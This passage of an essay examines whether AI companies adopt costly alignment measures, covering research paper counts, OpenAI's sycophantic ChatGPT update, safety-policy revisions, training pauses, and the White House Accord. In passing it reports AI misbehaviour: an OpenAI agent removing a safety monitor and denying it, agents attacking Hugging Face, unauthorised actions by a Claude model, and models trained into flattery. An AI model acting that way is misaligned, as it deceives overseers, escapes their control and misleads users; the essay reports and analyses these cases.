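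The failed prediction may be the most interesting result for alignment research. If people play much the same way at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, warning them that the danger is greater than they thought may not slow them down. But people who ignore the level of risk also won't speed up when researchers reduce it, so safer methods would keep more of their benefit than in Gan's model. One null result in a short game isn't enough to show that company leaders behave this way, and people may respond to a fall from 90% to 10% even if they don't respond to a fall to 60%.

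## Which alignment research companies take up

If companies adopt only the research that benefits them, there should be some sign of it in what they publish. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They put each paper into the category that fitted best, then considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

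| Area of research | Papers | What the company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | Indirect help in designing models, and appeal to technical recruits |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Access to higher-stakes markets |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
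| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly less capable products |
| Honesty | 3 | Much more dependable products |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some help with privacy law |
| Building misaligned models to study them ("model organisms") | 1 | Bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Some usefulness, but unclear blame for failures |
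| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, except being able to deploy models it doesn't trust |

The largest area fits the claim well. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to prefer ready-to-use human-feedback methods over ones like debate, because debate might take years to produce useful results. In debate, two AIs criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge.

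Commercial value explains the rest of the table less well. Honest AI would be very valuable commercially, but research on it produced only three papers, the same number as power-seeking research, which might make products worse. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, had 19 papers, though its benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of them, perhaps because of its history and values. Honesty research may have lagged because much of it was still too theoretical for companies to use.

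A count of zero doesn't mean that companies did nothing. The search missed work DeepMind had published on cooperation between AI systems. Companies also keep some research private, especially on robustness, since attackers could learn from it. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was explicitly about controlling misaligned AIs, so companies had hardly had time to respond.

Commercial incentives would better explain which topics companies study if researchers with nothing to sell chose different ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities' (795 of 6,899). (These totals add the safety papers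 to the lower totals in the paper's table, which otherwise fall short of the 9,439 papers it reports.) By this crude measure, companies gave safety slightly more attention than universities did.

The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left research on bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas like persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, where AI products are already causing harm. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does may lose sales or attract lawsuits. But the share of university papers was only 6%, and a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence that commercial incentives determine what gets studied. Academics may also be limited by a lack of data, because companies hold the records of how people use chatbots. The count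 left out system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of new models.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counted about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of them but led 42. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, led 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46. Company researchers contribute to a lot of work that outsiders lead, and a count based mainly on first authors misses most of that work.

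Paper counts don't measure spending either. A study of a small model may cost a few thousand dollars and an experiment on a large one can cost far more, but each may produce one paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) expresses doubt that the share of publications reveals much about a company's priorities. Paper counts also don't show which findings a company used in its products. To learn that, we need to know how the company decided what to release.

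### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

The decision behind OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, is unusually well documented. OpenAI published its own explanation, and more than 40 current and former employees later talked to The New York Times.

OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

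Suppose the main training signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter people even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried several versions on a small number of users. Users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). HH also did well in the standard tests, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so its leaders had to weigh the team's impression against HH's good results, and they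 decided to launch it.

OpenAI finished releasing HH, a new version of its model, on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's explanation is mostly that it didn't know about the sycophancy. It wrote that its tests weren't broad enough and that testers hadn't "explicitly flagged" the problem. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a chat channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded the team's concern as a formal test result.

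A researcher had identified the danger of sycophancy in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made that work part of the launch process. The company may not have known how bad HH was, but it had chosen how its staff spent their time.

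OpenAI's choice of a replacement is better evidence about incentives. It went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have meant an alignment tax in the form of lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI avoided that loss by making GG the default for hundreds of millions of people.

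A test for flattery might well have stopped HH. But the decision to restore GG suggests that knowing about the fault wouldn't always have been enough.

OpenAI then promised to let problems like deception and unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions, though some users complained that it was cold. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than the old model at detecting mental health problems.

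By October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality, though this doesn't mean it had undone its fix, since a chatbot can be friendly without flattering users. But the company had accepted some loss of popularity for a safer product, and within about two months it was under pressure to win that popularity back.

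Daily use is a risky target. When OpenAI and researchers at MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way, frequent use isn't good evidence that a chatbot is helping someone.

### Publishing bad news

Companies sometimes publish their models' worst behaviour, which they would have little reason to do if they took up only research that sells. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms to remain unattractive to companies because publishing them could alarm people, encourage regulation and help a court find that a company had known its products might be unsafe. But Anthropic pioneered this research and has since published its models' blackmail attempts and, in *Teaching Claude Why*, the failure of its first fix. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents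 had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. AI models helped write the test questions, and at least one OpenAI researcher checked each question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment among the companies rated in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But companies can get better at measuring danger while promising less about how they will respond to it. The same institute found that leading companies had weakened their safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

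Published assessments can serve a company's interests without directly selling anything, since they may attract researchers, reassure business customers or persuade a government that regulation is unnecessary. The company also chooses which tests to run and which results to release. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than its older ones, which is good publicity, though it admits that part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. It also disclosed that an agent lied about removing a monitor, which is much worse publicity. OpenAI might have expected the story to leak, but such disclosures are still hard to explain if the company cares only about sales.

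### Whose wishes GPT should serve

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. The firm limits on harm give some protection to people who aren't customers, and "care" includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

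This is intent alignment with limits. OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative. For example, if a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan, and it would break the rules if it insisted that the user first justify the business ethically.

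The October version kept this basic approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. OpenAI had removed a section called "love humanity", which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI also moved its rule about controlling side effects from the highest level, which users can't override, to a level they can. This may make little practical difference, but some side effects fall on people who have no say in what the user tells the model.

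OpenAI defends this policy by arguing that training models to obey only instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality for everyone. That worry is reasonable, and a similar one arises with an AI that decides which jobs should exist. The policy also lets OpenAI serve more paying customers. The Model Spec therefore supports the claim that companies build AI for the people who use it rather than for the public, but we can't tell from it how far revenue influenced the decision.

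OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise would rule out deliberately training a model to flatter people so that they keep talking to it. But OpenAI could still set a target for daily users, and it decides which time on its site counts as beneficial. The company also says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec.

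### Telling the motives apart

We learn little about a company's motives when it adopts an alignment method that works and also helps sell its products. Training on human feedback made models better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT popular, so a company might have used it whether it cared only about safety or only about revenue. If both kinds of company would adopt such a method 90% of the time, its adoption is not evidence for one motive over the other.

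A company's response to a method that makes its model safer but drives away 5% of its daily users would be far more informative about its priorities. Suppose a company that puts safety first would adopt the method 70% of the time, and one that puts revenue first would adopt it only 10% of the time. If we thought the two priorities equally likely beforehand, adoption would make it seven times as likely that the company puts safety first as that it puts revenue first.

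In real cases, concern for users is rarely easy to separate from concern for revenue. OpenAI withdrew HH after its customers complained, so both concerns favoured withdrawing it. GPT-5 is a somewhat better test, because OpenAI made the model less flattering and some customers liked it less. But by then, reports of people losing touch with reality while using ChatGPT had also given the company a commercial reason to make that change.

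The most useful evidence would be a company's own launch records. An outside researcher could list every alignment method the company had tried and its effects on safety, cost and use. The researcher could then check whether methods that worked but lost customers went into the product and were still there a year later. The list would have to include methods the company rejected, which seldom appear in papers. Even in the case of HH, the public knows mainly from employees who talked to reporters that the company chose the version with better daily use despite the tone team's objections.

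## What companies and governments did when safety was costly

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its public promises, though they can rarely see its launch records. The most useful cases are promises that later conflicted with the company's other interests, because keeping a promise shows little if the company would have done the same thing anyway.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, help people recognise AI-generated material and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for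 an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 earned no points.

Protecting weights is expensive. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected that meeting one security standard would take 5% to 10% of its employees. The expense may have been why companies scored poorly on protecting weights, but they also have a good reason to hide their precautions from thieves, and Wang and colleagues gave no points for precautions that a company kept secret. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they may have had little to guard. The scores also can't show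 whether the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them, and the White House had created no way to find out.

### Weaker promises to pause

Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

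| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute isn't a neutral examiner, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation early in 2026, and its president had already called binding safety standards "the only solution". The reviewers included David Krueger, who described the "ditch of danger", and Robert Trager, who worked on two of the race models. Axios reported that four of the companies didn't answer the institute's survey. That may have hurt their grades, because 10 of the 37 indicators concern sharing information. Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to download, objected that the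 method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger limits, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than the others, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

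OpenAI used to say that it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025).

This is partly reasonable, because a second dangerous model probably adds less danger than the first. But suppose five companies adopt the same rule, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a critical-risk model. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41%, and the rule would then allow the other four to follow.

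### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's change is the easiest to study because the company publishes every version of its policy and has explained its reasons at length. The 2025 policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. And if a model in training became too capable for the company's security, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and a higher number means stricter precautions.)

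Anthropic had already written in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to cross a threshold without similar precautions. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures. It still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on its rivals and involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

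| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe | Delay as needed to match their precautions |
| A rival adopts a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
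| Rivals are close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a race, the situation in which people most wanted the old promise to hold. The second row is more encouraging because it describes a company that will wait if the others do, which the more hopeful race models require.

Anthropic (2026) said that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company also said its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before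 they finish. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later precautions might be impossible for any one company, since the research organisation RAND reported that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and had argued for the change for about a year. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced the company to stop while its competitors carried on. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it.

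Even so, this is a problem for anyone who hopes that better evidence will restrain companies. When a finding carries a heavy penalty, a company has a reason not to make it, and this conflict of interest affects both how it tests its own models and how it interprets the results. Removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to be honest, but it also makes the finding less likely to change anything. Outside testing would avoid this trade-off, and the new policy requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances.

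Karnofsky also thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were achievable. Anthropic built filters that stop people using Claude to make biological weapons. This took cooperation from many departments, and he doubts the filters would have become as strong without a public commitment. He says getting one company to pause alone was never a main aim. Critics answered that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that some people had chosen careers on that basis. One argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever it likes.

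Both pressure and learning seem to have played a part. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons, so it applied the stricter precautions, which it later said came at "reasonable costs". It expected similar uncertainty at the next level, but Karnofsky thought that meeting the requirements might mean pausing for years, and the company removed the requirement. The main difference between the two cases was how much the company would have had to give up, as someone who thinks incentives decide outcomes would expect.

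But Anthropic couldn't have known in 2023 how inconclusive its tests would be. It also changed the policy before declaring that any model had reached the higher thresholds, when it could have waited and quietly decided that none had. And it took on some new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to do that.

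### Rules that companies interpret for themselves

A company can also leave the wording of a promise unchanged but interpret it in its own favor. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

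In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as "high" in cybersecurity ability. Its own framework seemed to require that models with that rating have precautions against acting on aims of their own, and OpenAI acknowledged that its precautions might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

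The same month, Google released an upgrade to a Gemini feature called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for its Gemini 3 Pro model. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's safety tests applied, though it later added that it had run some more tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

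These are a watchdog's interpretations, and each company had a defence. But nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle these disputes before the products went on sale. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in under half an hour, based on Gallagher's figure of $20 billion for its annual revenue. Anthropic supported the law but wrote a separate, less demanding document to comply with it, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

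### Two companies pause

OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Separately, it had concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that wasn't involved in the attack. Much of the work on Astra then had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

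OpenAI wrote that the new security had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research, but it didn't give a total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. That is twice the alignment tax that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive. But Leike was worried that customers would switch to another product, and OpenAI introduced this monitoring for training and testing inside the company, where customers don't see it.

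Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions and two other incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the start of September. In April, before these incidents, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Moving them may have been the larger sacrifice, since they would otherwise have been improving the company's products.

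The pauses are evidence that companies sometimes give up speed for safety, but they were short, and both companies had selfish reasons for them. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors might not want to own a company whose software breaks into other businesses. US lawmakers were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In addition, developers' interests are closer to the public's on loss of control than on any other part of alignment.

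OpenAI's response to Astra is better evidence than its response to Hugging Face that knowledge matters. Anyone could see that something had gone wrong at Hugging Face, whereas the concern about Astra came from tests and expert judgement before the model hurt anybody. OpenAI could have interpreted the test results more favourably, as it did with its own rules in February, but it announced the results the next day and accepted a delay.

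This also gives some support to the halt assumption, though OpenAI's leaders held back for only a few weeks, until they had met standards they had written themselves. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Wei Dai's worry about legible problems applies to leaders who stop for a visible problem and continue once it appears to be fixed. The pause would not have addressed any important problem that the new requirements missed.

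The companies' promises were a poor guide to what they did. Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause in February, clarified in April that it remained free to pause, and did so that summer. Adler welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company can't plan around a rival's pause if it learns about it only afterwards, so even a sincere pause does little to persuade other companies that they can safely slow down too.

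### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments influence AI companies by buying from them as well as by regulating them. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million, came soon after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon had probably chosen xAI before the incident, and it wasn't favouring xAI over more careful companies, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts of the same size that summer. But a public alignment failure evidently didn't disqualify a supplier. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

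Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could also drive away businesses that work for the military. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

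Anthropic accepted a loss to keep a limit on military use in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. The contract was worth at most about 1% of a year's revenue, though the label put much more at risk. A company that refuses some military uses loses sales but can go on developing its models as fast as before. If it paused for long, it could lose its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its future revenue. One company's choices in one week can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that companies will give up money for safety more readily than their position in a race.

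The dispute was also about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that the law should set them, because voters can replace a government but not a software supplier. Anthropic could reply that a company doesn't have to sell its product for every legal use, and that laws written before this technology existed may allow surveillance that few voters would approve of.

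The institute's reviewers thought Anthropic had refused too little, and criticised it for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The two limits Anthropic defended in February were what remained of a much broader ban.

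## Whether persuading leaders changes what happens

A small number of people decided that Anthropic would refuse the Pentagon and stop promising to pause. If people like these determine what companies do with a safety finding, a researcher's best use of that finding may be to convince them. But persuasion can fail because a leader doesn't understand the danger, has a reason not to understand it, or understands it but can't act.

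### Leaders who don't understand

The person who compiled the list of neglected AI safety problems behind the November 2025 argument felt some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. As a shortcut, they suggested convincing leaders that there are probably important problems neither the leaders nor their advisers can see, so that leaders would know it's risky to launch a system just because the visible problems are solved. A reader replied that the best way to do this was to find at least one problem that had once looked obscure and later turned out to have a clear route to catastrophe, but the reader hadn't noticed many such cases.

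The heads of the leading companies already know about the basic danger. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched xAI.

People who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn much from them, so it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it also served his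 interests as the head of an AI company.

### Leaders with a reason not to understand

Having a stake in a question can change how people read evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of volunteers play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both players read the same case file and then tried to agree on a settlement, losing money if they failed. 28% of pairs failed to agree when players knew their side before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The stakes during the bargaining were the same, so the difference came from knowing their side while reading.

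AI executives nearly always favor one side before they see the evidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings may have been vague, or mixed in with false alarms, but the executives judging them also had products to launch.

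In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion have large financial stakes in the company.

Explaining the danger more clearly may not help much with this problem. A company could do more by deciding, before it knows which launch is at stake, which test results would stop a launch, or by having outsiders interpret the results. But outsiders may have conflicts of interest too. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes distrust of independent safety groups because some have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

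### Leaders who can't act

According to the November argument, investors will press a worried leader to speed up again, or the leader will be replaced or outcompeted. Another part of the argument is that many founders and early employees of AI companies started out very concerned about safety, and their companies are now racing. Investor pressure, the threat of replacement and competition have different remedies, so it matters which is strongest.

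People often cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as proof that investors win. The company was controlled by a non-profit board whose directors had no duty to make money for anyone. On November 17, they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many owned stakes in OpenAI that they expected to sell soon at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

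The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But the episode shows that legal control of an AI company gives a board little power if the staff and the money can go elsewhere. A board that tried to slow the company down could have faced the same threat of departures, unless the staff agreed with it.

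Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection from shareholders, according to Fortune's account of the company's October 26, 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

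Investors who dislike a slowdown therefore can't vote it down, but they can sell their shares. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips and lower the value of its employees' stock.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do without losing control. Suppose a founder owned 2% of a company worth $2 trillion. That stake would be worth $40 billion, or $8 billion after the gifts. If slowing down halved the company's value, the founder would lose $4 billion instead of $20 billion. The gifts would weaken the founder's financial reason to hurry but not remove it.

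A critic of the November argument pointed out that it seems to imply leaders would be easier to convince if power were more concentrated, with no investors to answer to. At Anthropic, anyone who convinces a few founders has more or less convinced the company. But if the founders are wrong, shareholders can't correct them, though the trust could still replace most of the board.

None of this protects Anthropic from its competitors. If shareholders were the main obstacle, its founders should be unusually free to slow down alone, yet in September Amodei asked for companies to coordinate on limiting their speed. The founders may not want to slow down alone, or they may fear that a rival would overtake them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both see themselves in a kind of prisoner's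 dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026, many people tried to persuade AI leaders to slow down, and the leaders publicly agreed. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI lost control of a group of its agents, which attacked Hugging Face.

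In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a similar warning.

Amodei published his first essay on the morning of Saturday, September 12. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, but not to stop training models. About an hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) gives this timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* and notes that the leaders hadn't yet shown that they meant the same thing by "slow".

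Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the US and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

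Amodei acknowledges that the second step has a limit, because Chinese developers will pull ahead if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China. He also writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is only nine months, the democracies can't gain a year without China's cooperation, however well their own companies cooperate.

International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported on September 15 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a new body to set common safety standards. President Trump, meanwhile, wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he wouldn't stifle or slow the technology.

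### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
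2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says governments may eventually want to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

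The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan points out that it also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and that each company could still go as fast as it liked even if Congress made all four layers compulsory. Unpublished audits may help a board discover that its own company is careless, but they can't reassure rivals that the company is being careful, which is the reassurance leaders in a prisoner's dilemma lack.

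Persuading the company heads wasn't enough to get a common speed limit. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and the president hadn't been persuaded. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. The law may explain why the companies didn't agree on a joint limit, but it didn't prevent any of them from slowing down alone.

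### Did development slow down?

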